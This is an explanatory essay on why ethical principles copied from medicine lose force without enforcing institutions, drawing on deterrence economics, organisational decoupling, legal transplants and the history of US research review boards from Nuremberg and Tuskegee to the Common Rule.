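# Why borrowed ethical principles lose force without the institutions that enforced them

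## What makes an ethical principle binding, and what is lost when only its words are copied?

An ethical principle is a general statement about how people ought to act, such as "do no harm", that does not settle what to do in a given case. Professions, companies and governments write principles into codes, often borrowing the wording from an older field with a good reputation. Social scientists, and more recently developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have often borrowed from medical ethics. In medicine, however, licensing boards, committees, funders and courts support the principles, and copying the text does not bring those institutions with it. A principle is binding when it changes what people do even where following it is against their interests. This section is about how much of that force comes from the words and how much from the institutions behind them.

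Suppose a doctor and an AI developer each work under a rule against avoidable harm. The doctor prescribes a drug without reading the patient's record, which lists an allergy, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The developer releases a chatbot without running a safety test that colleagues had asked for, and its advice about mixing medicines puts a user in intensive care too. The patient can sue or complain to a medical board, which can suspend or revoke the doctor's licence, and the hospital can stop the doctor from treating anyone there. The developer's employer can dismiss the developer, the injured user may sue the company, and in some places a regulator may fine it. But no board can stop the developer from doing the same work at another company, because nobody needs a personal licence to build a chatbot.

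Several terms describe what backs the doctor's rule. A *code of ethics* is a written list of principles and duties that a profession, association or company issues for its own people, such as the American Medical Association's. An *enforcement institution* is a body or legal rule that can find breaches of a norm and penalize them, such as the medical board. *Licensing* is a legal rule that only approved people or firms may do certain work, such as surgery, and the licensor can withdraw its approval. An *institutional review board* (IRB) is a US committee that must approve covered research on people before it begins, such as a trial of a new drug on hospital patients. Similar committees in other countries are called research ethics committees. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, as when a court orders the doctor to pay for the patient's months of care. To decide whether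 the doctor was at fault, the court compares the doctor's conduct with a *standard of care*, the level of caution it expects, which here includes reading the allergy list as a competent colleague would have done.

The developer does answer to an employer. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In agent accountability, someone who has delegated a task checks the work against agreed terms, as an employer does. In forensic accountability, people trace a harm to whoever caused it and demand sanctions or redress under general moral or legal standards. An institution can have strong agent accountability but very little forensic accountability. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect.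 Similarly, a developer can satisfy every term of an employment contract and still owe nothing, in practice, to a hospital patient.

### The six jobs of enforcement

"Enforcement" suggests punishment, but punishing is only one of the things that medicine's institutions do. It helps to separate six jobs.

| Job | In the doctor's case | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning principles into specific duties | "Do no harm" becomes "check for allergies before prescribing" | Professional associations, regulators, review boards, courts |
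| Finding breaches | Someone notices the bad prescription | Inspectors, auditors, whistleblowers, the press, injured people |
| Judging them independently | A panel with no stake in the hospital decides who was at fault | Courts, disciplinary tribunals |
| Penalising them | The board suspends the licence | Licensing boards, funders, criminal courts |
| Compensating the injured | The patient receives money for treatment and lost earnings | Civil courts, insurers |
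| Controlling who may change the rule | The doctor cannot rewrite the duty after the event | Legislatures, regulators, professional bodies |

Few institutions do all six. A review board turns principles into conditions on a particular study and can refuse permission, but it does not compensate volunteers who are harmed. A civil court can award compensation, but only after somebody sues. The last job is easy to overlook because it rarely comes up in an old profession like medicine, where no single doctor can change the duties of doctors. A company that wrote its own code can change it as soon as following it becomes expensive.

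The first job must come before most of the others, because an inspector can check whether a doctor looked at the allergy list but not whether the doctor was "beneficent". Lechterman similarly argues that the main task of accountability in general is to verify compliance with principles that people have already settled, and that no theory of accountability can supply those principles. Lechterman adds that formal mechanisms can still do some good before the principles are settled, because they can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing that people can recognize without a fine-grained standard.

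### When a self-interested actor keeps a norm

The simplest account of why penalties work comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a variable for everything else, including a person's willingness to break the law.

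Adapted to ethical norms, with the catch-all split into two parts, the condition is that a self-interested actor keeps the norm when

*p* × *F* + *R* + *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty, *R* the cost to reputation, *C* the cost to conscience and *G* the gain from breaking the norm.

Suppose an actor gains 10 by breaking a norm and faces a penalty of 100 if caught, leaving reputation and conscience aside for now. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is 5, and the actor who breaks the norm comes out 5 ahead on average. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 20, and the actor comes out 10 behind. The actor switches from breaking the norm to following it when the chance of detection rises above 10%, even though the norm's wording hasn't changed.

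When a field with no inspectors or penalties copies that text, the first term is zero, and the norm holds only for people whose losses from reputation and conscience together exceed 10. Copying the text doesn't change *p* or *F*, but it may change *R* and *C*. An engineer may take the code to heart, or a customer may hold the company to its published word. These effects may be enough for people with strong consciences, but copying the words has no other effect, and even the reputational effect depends on somebody finding out about a breach.

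In Becker's model, if people are indifferent to risk, a regulator could do as well by raising the penalty to 400 and leaving detection at 5%, since the expected penalty is again 20. Catching people costs money, so if only the product *p* × *F* mattered, the cheapest policy would be the odd one of catching almost nobody and punishing those few very harshly. For people who like risk, certainty matters more than severity, and Becker cites two early studies of seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect.

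Later research is consistent with this. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, adopted that conclusion in *Five Things About Deterrence*, where it tells policymakers that harsher punishment does little to deter crime. For borrowed codes, this suggests that finding breaches, the second of the six jobs, matters more than the size of the fine.

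Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that deterrence often works and that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in it, but also reports that researchers regard deterrence as a costly way to get minor gains in compliance, and that other approaches are at least as powerful and cheaper. If so, *C* may deserve more attention than the model gives it. All of this research concerns crime, and we can only guess how far it applies to professionals and companies. A firm with a legal department may well calculate more carefully than a burglar, and it may also have more reputation to lose.

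Becker's model also includes the cost of detecting violations, which helps explain why codes are copied without the institutions that enforced them. Detection requires people, and in the 1960s wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of US police costs. Copying a code takes an afternoon, but enforcing it means paying inspectors every year.

### Adopting a rule without following it

The model so far includes only organisations that keep a norm or break it. In practice, an organisation can also adopt a norm, publish it, appoint someone to look after it, and carry on as before. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, and the classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977).

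They argue that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency to survive. Investors, courts, governments and staff must regard them as proper organisations, which they achieve by having the offices, policies and programmes that such organisations are expected to have. These structures often conflict with the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different parts of society expect different things. An organisation that enforced all its formal rules would create a public record of its inconsistencies. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure without making the work follow it. Their goals become vague, managers leave the details to professionals, and inspections become ceremonial.

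One of their examples, the No Smoking sign, is very close to an ethics code. A company needs the signs "regardless of their enforcement" because they help it avoid charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, stop the state from closing its building, even if nobody stops smoking.

In the model, a copied code can therefore be worse than no code. If outsiders treat the code as evidence of good conduct and look no further, adopting it lowers both the chance of detection and the reputational damage from carrying on as before. Meyer and Rowan write that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies do tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value, because relying on categories is easier than inspecting. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, add that an organisation that decouples has to avoid scrutiny, or at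 least control it, because close inspection would expose it.

Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence and good faith around such structures are "in no way fraudulent", and that people who commit themselves to the façade often also commit themselves to making things work backstage, so this is not a theory of hypocrisy. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse overall, and their paper illustrates its propositions but does not test them. A structure that exists only on paper can also grow into a practice, at least when there is a law behind it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite work by Lauren Edelman, who found that US employment equity laws led organisations to change their formal structure first and their practice afterwards, although the organisations had a good deal of say in what counted as compliance.

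### Why organisations copy one another's codes

Decoupling explains how an organisation can keep a code it does not follow, but not why so many organisations end up with nearly the same code. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) names three pressures that make organisations in one field alike. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a state or a large funder. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that does not know what to do copies one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training and idea of proper conduct to every employer.

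All three acted on WNET, a public television station in New York that the two authors watched in the 1980s. In Harrison's (2024) retelling in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, the Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, and the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who used the same few standard models with different clients. They advised replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

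*The Iron Cage Revisited* also argues that once a new practice has spread past a certain threshold, adopting it brings organisations legitimacy but no longer improves their performance. It hypothesises that organisations imitate others more when they are unsure which means will achieve their ends, and when the ends themselves are ambiguous. Both conditions hold in a young field looking for an ethics code, because its members do not know what would make their products safe or fair and have not agreed what "fair" means. On this account, they would be expected to copy the most respected code they can find, and medicine's is an obvious candidate. This process does not favour codes that would work in the new field.

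The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson find that, after three decades, researchers still have not agreed on what it means for organisations to become similar, which makes it hard to determine how far the facts support the claim. One study found that US college programmes grew more varied as the field matured. Another found that British public organisations were highly similar when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less so when it measured convergence on a common practice. This is roughly what one would expect if organisations copied words more readily than conduct, though the study was not designed to show this.

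### What happened to copied legal systems

Law provides the best large-scale test of copying, because whole countries have imported legal codes. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) covers forty-nine countries. It classes ten as origins, which developed their formal law largely at home, and thirty-nine as transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Twenty-eight transplants met neither condition.

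Japan and Colombia are near opposite ends of the range between adapting borrowed law and copying it. Japanese reformers introduced Western law piecemeal through the courts from the 1870s. They drafted codes on the French model, then switched mainly to the German one and left room for local custom. Colombia adopted the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators removed a rule requiring state approval for new corporations while the rule was still common in Europe, then restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it. The records contain no explanation for either change.

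"Legality" was an index of how well legal institutions work in practice. It combined five survey measures from 1980 to 1995: the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks of expropriation and of broken contracts. How a country had received its law was more strongly associated with its score than which legal family the law came from. With membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, held constant, unreceptive transplants scored 70% of a standard deviation lower, while receptive transplants did as well as the origins. French law, the family with the worst results, was associated with a drop of 48% of a standard deviation. On a different index from 1997–98, the gap between the two drops widened, to 87% for unreceptive transplants against 35% for French law.

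Forty-nine countries is a small sample, and classifying a country as "receptive" takes historical judgment, although the results held when the doubtful cases were reclassified. OECD membership predicted legality more strongly than either the manner of reception or the legal family, and only four of the twenty-eight unreceptive transplants were members. The receptive group also includes settler colonies such as Australia and Canada, where English migrants brought English law. These countries differ from Peru or Indonesia in many ways besides their familiarity with the common law.

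The study suggests that missing enforcement institutions may not fully explain why borrowed ethical principles lose force. The countries that copied foreign law had courts and judges, but they often lacked a public that understood the rules and wanted to use them, and lawyers who could develop them. As a result, the enforcement institutions themselves worked badly. Berkowitz and colleagues mention firms in early twentieth-century China that called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses, which is a form of decoupling. If this reading is right, poor fit can cause weak enforcement, and a field that imported a review board along with the principles might find that the board did not work either.

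### Other reasons why a copied principle might lose force

A borrowed principle may therefore lose force for reasons other than missing enforcement. It may fit the new field badly because it answers a problem that people there do not have. Its wording may be so vague that nobody can tell when someone has broken it. People in the new field may also serve aims that conflict with the principle. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has drawn this contrast between AI and medicine, where practitioners share the aim of helping the patient. Competition may also weaken the principle, since a firm that keeps a costly norm can lose business to a firm that does not.

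These explanations overlap with the one about enforcement more than they first seem to. Competition raises the gain from breaking a norm. Vague wording lowers the chance of detection, because an inspector cannot tell a breach from compliance. Conflicting aims weaken conscience, and poor fit probably does too. But the problems they describe need different remedies. A regulator works well against competition, because a penalty that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of cheating. If a principle makes no sense in its new setting, however, a stricter regulator would only produce more paperwork. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which the enforcement changed while the words stayed the same.

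## Did medicine's own principles bind before anyone enforced them?

In American medical research, enforcement changed while the main principle stayed much the same. The principle that researchers need a person's consent before experimenting on them was in print well before the Second World War, but the US government did not make prior committee review a condition of grants for research on people until 1966. Researchers' conduct before then shows how far the principle bound them without enforcement.

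### What researchers did while the codes had no enforcer

The German interior ministry issued guidelines on new treatments and human experiments in February 1931, after a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine killed more than seventy infants in Lübeck. The guidelines prohibited experiments on anyone who had not consented. Historians disagree about whether they had the force of law, but the Nazi government never repealed them. Nazi doctors nevertheless froze, infected and poisoned prisoners in concentration camps. Germany had courts and medical authorities during this time, but they answered to the government that wanted the experiments.

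In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people for these and other medical crimes, and their judgment set out ten principles, known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential"; others limit the risk and require a worthwhile purpose. In June 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which gave more attention than the Code to research on patients under treatment.

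The Nuremberg tribunal punished the defendants it convicted, but no permanent body took over its work. ACHRE, a US federal committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments, cites the legal scholar George Annas, who traced the Nuremberg Code through American court decisions. The earliest majority opinion he found that expressly mentioned the Code was from 1973.

American hospitals did little with the Code either. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) describes a 1962 survey sent to 86 departments of medicine, fifteen years after Nuremberg. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of those applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

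Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, reviewed 100 consecutive articles from 1964 "in an excellent journal" and found serious ethical concerns in twelve, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. His 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 studies. In one, a researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled. The parents had agreed, and the researcher reasoned that the children would catch hepatitis there anyway. According to *Public Health Classics*, some colleagues were angry with Beecher and complained that he had broken professional etiquette by speaking in public and had made exceptional cases look common.

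Twelve in a hundred is a rough figure because it depends on one person's judgment. A journal article also need not mention how the researchers obtained consent, so some of the other 88 may have been no better. Articles from 1964 report work from earlier years, so the count is evidence about the Nuremberg Code but hardly about Helsinki. Still, it suggests that the principle bound some people and not others. The sociologist Bernard Barber and colleagues later interviewed researchers about their own practices and likewise concluded that a large majority seemed to live up to high ethical standards but "a significant minority may not".

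The lapses may have had causes other than missing enforcement. Beecher thought the Code fit research practice poorly because it naively assumed that consent was easy to obtain, and that many researchers ignored the requirement because it was hard to meet. *Report on Charge III*, written by Katz, Brown and colleagues for a federal inquiry that reported in 1973, put more weight on vagueness. It argued that short codes without commentary raised more questions than they answered, and that codes describing ideal conduct invited neglect. The codes also conflicted. The American Medical Association's guidelines allowed research on children only when competent adults could not serve as subjects, while Helsinki had no such rule, and a researcher who noticed the difference had nobody to ask about it.

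The New York Board of Regents, which has power over medical licences in the state, could already punish an individual doctor. In July 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, ran a study at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn in which 22 patients received injections of live cancer cells. The patients knew the procedure was experimental but not that the cells were cancerous. Southam was satisfied that the injections were safe and thought the word "cancer" would upset people needlessly. Three of the hospital's doctors objected and reported the study. The Board found Southam and the hospital's director of medicine, Emanuel Mandel, guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct. It put both on probation for a year.

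The licensing system partly worked, but it acted after the injections, depended on colleagues willing to complain, and let both men keep practising. Southam's reputation among cancer researchers does not seem to have suffered much. The American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and president the following year.

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed syphilis in 399 Black men in Alabama for forty years, from 1932, without treating them. The men believed they were receiving medical care. Researchers knew by the mid-1940s that penicillin worked against syphilis, but they still withheld it. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the study was no secret, because its researchers published their findings in medical journals while it ran. Any doctor who read them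 could have found the breach, but no independent body had the job of judging it. The study ended after the reporter Jean Heller reported it to the general public in July 1972.

### How review became a condition of funding

The American system of prior review began in 1953, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, opened its research hospital, the Clinical Center. NIH had a committee examine every project that used healthy volunteers. Projects on patients went to the committee only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice. Frankel reports that officials considered it intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient. The committee made recommendations, and the NIH director made the final decision.

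None of this applied to the universities and hospitals that received NIH grants. In the late 1950s the NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or a similar code for them, but gave up because one code could not cover the whole range of biomedical experiments. Grant reviewers judged scientific merit and relied on their own sense of ethics.

Two incidents helped change this. In the first, a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone else there. James Shannon, the NIH director, thought the operation had no prospect of helping the patient or yielding new knowledge. The second was the Brooklyn case, which the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, had helped to fund. At a meeting of its advisory council in September 1965, one participant worried that the Service would "look pretty bad" in court because it had no way to notice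 such problems. The hospital later asked the Service to take over its defence in a lawsuit, and the Service refused.

An internal NIH group had advised against federal standards in 1964 because it thought they would inhibit or distort research. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory". The advisory council also did not want a detailed code, and chose to regulate the procedure instead. On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General announced that the Service would award no grant for clinical research on people unless the applicant explained how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the project. The committee had to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods for obtaining consent, and the balance of risks and potential medical benefits. A revision in July let an institution cover all its projects with one written promise, called an *assurance*. In December the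 Service made clear that the rule covered behavioural and social research too.

Confrey, who ran the NIH's grants division, reports in *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects* that from 1 November 1966 no institution could receive a grant for research on people without an acceptable assurance. By July 1967 more than 1,000 institutions had submitted one, and none had refused. Confrey left open whether they agreed with the policy or feared losing their grants. Either way, the funding requirement secured in about a year the compliance that the Nuremberg Code had not secured in nearly two decades. The rule contained no new moral principle, and Frankel notes that institutions did not even have to adopt a particular set of ethical principles, as long as their procedures met the Public Health Service's requirements.

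However, an institution can give an assurance without following it in practice, and Katz and colleagues thought that many did. They called prior review an important advance, but found that researchers far too often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance", that committees often neglected studies after approving them, and that the government had no effective procedure for dealing with institutions that disregarded its policy. The committees did the first of the six jobs of enforcement, turning principles into specific duties, but had only vague standards to guide them. Nobody had arranged to compensate injured subjects.

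The rule also had a large gap, because it covered only research that the Public Health Service paid others to do. The Service adopted similar requirements for its own research in October 1967, yet the Tuskegee study continued for almost five more years. No outside funder could threaten the Service with the loss of a grant, as the Service could threaten a university. Katz and colleagues therefore proposed a permanent national board, independent of the department that both funded and conducted research, with power over at least all federally supported research. They also wanted insurance that would compensate injured subjects without proof of fault.

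Congress considered several bills after Tuskegee, including one for a separate federal agency. Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, shows that officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW) began planning formal regulations within weeks of the revelations, partly to keep Congress from imposing its own. Under the regulation of 30 May 1974, the department would not support any activity that put human subjects at risk unless the organisation had set up a review committee (DHEW, 1974). The National Research Act of 12 July gave the review boards a basis in statute and created a temporary national commission to identify the ethical principles behind them, but it did not create the permanent board that Katz and colleagues had wanted.

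The commission's answer was the Belmont Report, which has three principles:

- **Respect for persons:** treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot. In research, this leads to informed consent.
- **Beneficence:** avoid harm, and secure as much benefit as possible. A board applies this by weighing a study's risks against its benefits.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which governs the choice of subjects. The Tuskegee researchers put all the burden on poor Black men, while others stood to gain from the findings.

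*The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1978) came twelve years after the grant rule, so American medicine had a means of enforcement before it had an official statement of the principles. Reviewers did not need an agreed philosophy to recognise that doctors should not inject people with cancer cells while describing the injections only vaguely. The report contained no specific recommendations for administrative action, and the commission asked the department to adopt it whole as policy. The department wrote new regulations in light of the report in 1981. Ten years later, according to the Congressional Research Service, 16 federal agencies adopted the core of those regulations, which became known as the Common Rule.

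### Who can stop a study, and how

The review board has the most direct power. It can demand changes before a study begins, refuse approval, or suspend a study that has gone wrong. A university's managers can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. The funding agency can withdraw its money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial of an experimental drug or device, no matter who is paying for it.

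A federal oversight office can suspend an institution's assurance, without which the institution cannot carry out federally funded research on people. In May 1999 the office suspended the assurance of Duke University's medical centre because of failings in its review system. The suspension affected some 2,000 studies. In July 2001 the office suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study. Roche had inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that older medical literature had linked to lung damage.

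Both suspensions lasted less than a week, but they were a far heavier penalty than a year's probation for one doctor. They stopped the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong, so everyone at a university had a reason to care whether its review board did its job. The overseer had a weakness until 2000, because it was part of the NIH, whose main business was funding research. The government moved it out after Jesse Gelsinger's death in a clinical trial in 1999 prompted new scrutiny of the rules.

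The power to stop a study works best when the researcher cannot go elsewhere. In *Research Ethics From the Inside*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the former chair of a consulting firm's review board recalls that the firm could not begin work with human subjects, or earn revenue from it, until the board approved the project. One client, a law firm defending a manufacturer that had polluted a town's water, wanted a study whose design would have understated the health effects. The board strengthened the design, and the client cancelled the contract. The chair suspects the client then found a more obliging contractor.

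This system still has gaps. Research that uses no federal money and involves no FDA-regulated product can fall outside the federal rules, unless an institution or a state chooses to cover it. Almost half a century after Katz and colleagues asked for no-fault insurance, Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) noted in *Back to WHAT?* that American research sponsors had no legal obligation to pay for the medical care of participants injured by their studies, and that few did.

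### What else changed at the same time

The threat of losing funding may not be the only reason written principles began to work after 1966, because much else was changing. According to Schrag, the NIH's budget grew from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion by 1966. That growth meant more experiments and more opportunities for abuse. It also made the threat effective, since a hospital would lose little if a funder that supplied only a small share of its research money withdrew. Congress had also passed a law in 1962 requiring consent in tests of experimental drugs.

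Public attitudes were also changing. Newspapers covered the Brooklyn case, and officials were already discussing the ethics of research when Beecher's article appeared, four months after the grant rule. Declining public trust in doctors might have both prompted the rule and made researchers more careful, even if the rule itself had no effect.

Changing attitudes do not easily explain the timing of the assurances, because more than a thousand institutions are unlikely to have all changed their attitudes around a funding deadline. The case that enforcement changed the paperwork is therefore strong, but the case that it changed how researchers treated people is weaker. To measure the change in treatment, someone would have to repeat Beecher's count on articles from, say, 1984, using the same standard, and find out what the articles left out.

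### Trial registration as a cleaner test

*Evolution of informed consent in research* recounts that Beecher also argued that journals should not publish results from unethical research. Four decades later, leading medical journals used the same threat to get drug trials publicly registered. Drug companies could run several trials and publish only the flattering ones, and a public register that listed each trial at its start would make this harder to hide. A 1997 US law already required many trials of drugs for serious diseases to be registered, but compliance was patchy.

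In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it. The condition applied to trials that began enrolling patients in July 2005 or later, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the US register ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

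Attitudes to openness can hardly have changed that much in one summer. The penalty was also close to certain, because an editor could look up a registration number in a minute, and it took away something that academic researchers value highly. However, part of the jump came from a backlog of older trials, and the quality of the entries was uneven. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials in three fields and found that fewer than half were adequately registered, meaning that the researchers had registered the trial before it ended and clearly stated its main outcome. Some journals evidently did not check registration, or did not mind if it was inadequate.

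Reporting results is a separate duty, which Congress tried to enforce with fines. A 2007 law required many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law and its later regulations. They found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all (*The Lancet*, 2020). The government had not yet fined anyone. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed.

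On paper the fine is the harsher penalty, since a company that was a year late could owe more than $3 million. But as Becker's model implies, a fine that nobody imposes adds nothing to the expected cost of breaking the rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the law, because registering a trial is much easier than preparing its results, and a company may have good commercial reasons to keep disappointing results quiet. The duty also didn't fail completely, since most of the trials did eventually report, whether out of conscience, concern for reputation or worry about future fines.

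### Do review boards protect people?

The registration figures at least measure what the rule was meant to change, whereas most of the available figures on review boards only count committees, assurances and approvals. A board that approves every study after careful improvements can have the same approval rate as one that approves every study unread.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system undercover and published the results in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after operations, then sent a study proposal to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, and one of their reviewers called it the worst thing they had ever seen. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously. The investigators also registered a fictitious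 review board with the federal government and obtained a federal assurance for the company.

Three boards are far too few to estimate how often bad proposals get through, and the GAO chose commercial boards, which depend on fees from the companies whose studies they review. The test does show that a sponsor with a dangerous product needed approval from only one careless board, even if two others had rightly refused. Coast closed later that year, after the FDA intervened and the case became public.

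When the GAO returned to the subject in 2023, it counted about 2,300 review boards in the United States. The federal research-protection office carried out only a handful of routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged about 130 board inspections a year. Even at the FDA's pace, visiting every board once would take more than seventeen years. A careless board is therefore unlikely to be caught, so even the severe penalty it risks is a weak deterrent.

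The GAO also found that the two agencies had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect people, and recommended that they examine ways to do so. Critics are therefore right that review boards are little tested, which limits how much anyone should expect from copying them into another field. The boards may still be useful, since a study that a board improved or stopped may leave no injured patient to count. Good evidence shows that a funder can make institutions set up review boards and that those boards can delay or refuse a study, but the number of injuries they have prevented since 1966 is unknown.

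## What happened when medical research ethics reached the social sciences?

Officials who funded medical research wrote the review rule of 1966, but by the end of that year it also covered psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists. Its principles, that people should consent to research and that researchers should not harm them, have since reached social research in places with very different institutions. American universities received review boards along with the principles. Companies that paid for their own research had no duty to set up a board, and the University of Zurich had a committee whose advice did not bind researchers.

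### How conversations came under a rule for experiments

Dael Wolfle, who helped write the 1965 recommendation behind the rule, later said it was "most assuredly not our intent" to cover surveys, questionnaires or records. But according to the historian Zachary Schrag, who reconstructed these decisions from government archives, NIH director James Shannon thought that a scientist with a needle caused less trouble than one who "probes into the sex life of an insecure person". In 1965 Congressman Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on invasions of privacy, including personality tests for federal employees. He asked the Public Health Service to keep the tests it sponsored voluntary and private, but did not ask for committees to review them in advance.

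Social scientists objected to the extension before it took effect. At a meeting the NIH called in June 1966, they accepted that their research could invade privacy or cause distress. But the sociologist Gresham Sykes reported that even those who wanted clearer ethical standards had "serious reservations" about the new policy. They feared that committees would be overzealous, would not understand the fields they judged, or would approve studies without properly reviewing them. The American Sociological Association called the review system "far too weighty and rigid" for most behavioural research.

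The anthropologist Margaret Mead objected that "anthropological research does not have subjects," because anthropologists work with informants who trust them. In a drug trial, researchers know beforehand what they will do to the subject. An anthropologist who lives in a village for a year cannot write out the questions in advance, and the villagers can usually stop talking when they like.

On 12 December 1966 the Public Health Service applied its requirement for committee review to the social sciences, though it conceded that many tests and questionnaires might not need the subject's full consent. Few committees seem to have looked at nonmedical research until 1971. That April the Service's parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, extended the requirement to all the research it sponsored, and in December its guide for institutions listed discomfort, harassment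 and invasion of privacy as possible harms.

After Tuskegee, Congress limited the National Research Act to "biomedical and behavioral research", but the department's regulations, rushed out a few weeks earlier, had no such limit. The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report then paid little attention to social science. Its staff sociologist warned that the commission was extending the regulations to educational research that "we have not looked in any detail at". In a footnote to the report, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a later body. Yet Schrag (2011) recalled in an interview that he took the standard ethics course for university researchers, which presented the report's principles as the basis of "all human subject research".

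The commission's definitions mattered more than its footnote. The commission defined research as a formal investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a phrase intended to separate research from ordinary medical treatment. It defined a human subject as anyone a researcher obtained data from by interacting with them. Together, the two definitions covered almost any scholar who asked a living person questions.

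By 1979 the department's own lawyers were arguing that most surveys were harmless and that reviewing them all would distract boards from riskier work. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led the opposition outside government. He had joined it in 1975, when the review board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a colleague not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, proposed that research on competent adults should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or withholding something they needed or were used to getting.

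The department did not adopt Pattullo's test, but its 1981 regulations exempted most surveys and interviews. An interview needed review only if the person was identifiable, the answers could bring legal trouble or damage the person's finances or job prospects, and the questions concerned sensitive behaviour such as drug use. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart", since most of their research was now exempt.

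The exemption did not last. The Common Rule of 1991 dropped the condition about sensitive behaviour and added damage to "reputation" to the list of harms. A scholar who asked named factory workers about quarrels in their union could now need approval, because a frank answer might embarrass somebody. In 1995 federal officials advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether they were exempt, so a scholar had to submit a project to the university to find out whether it needed review. Many universities had also promised to apply the federal standards to research the government did not fund.

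Oral historians, who record people's memories of events, spent years negotiating with regulators over whether their work counted as research. Federal agencies settled the question in their favor in January 2017, half a century after the Surgeon General's policy, when they published the revised Common Rule. The rule, which took general effect two years later, does not count oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship as research when they focus directly on the specific people the scholar collects information about. A historian who records a senator's recollections therefore needs no review. An anthropologist who interviews thirty fishermen to describe the customs of fishing villages still comes under the rule, though the study may qualify for an exemption.

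### Did the boards protect anyone?

American universities did enforce the principles. Researchers who defy the ethics board can lose funding, a degree or a promotion, so most comply even when they think the board is wrong. Critics question whether this compliance benefits the people in the studies.

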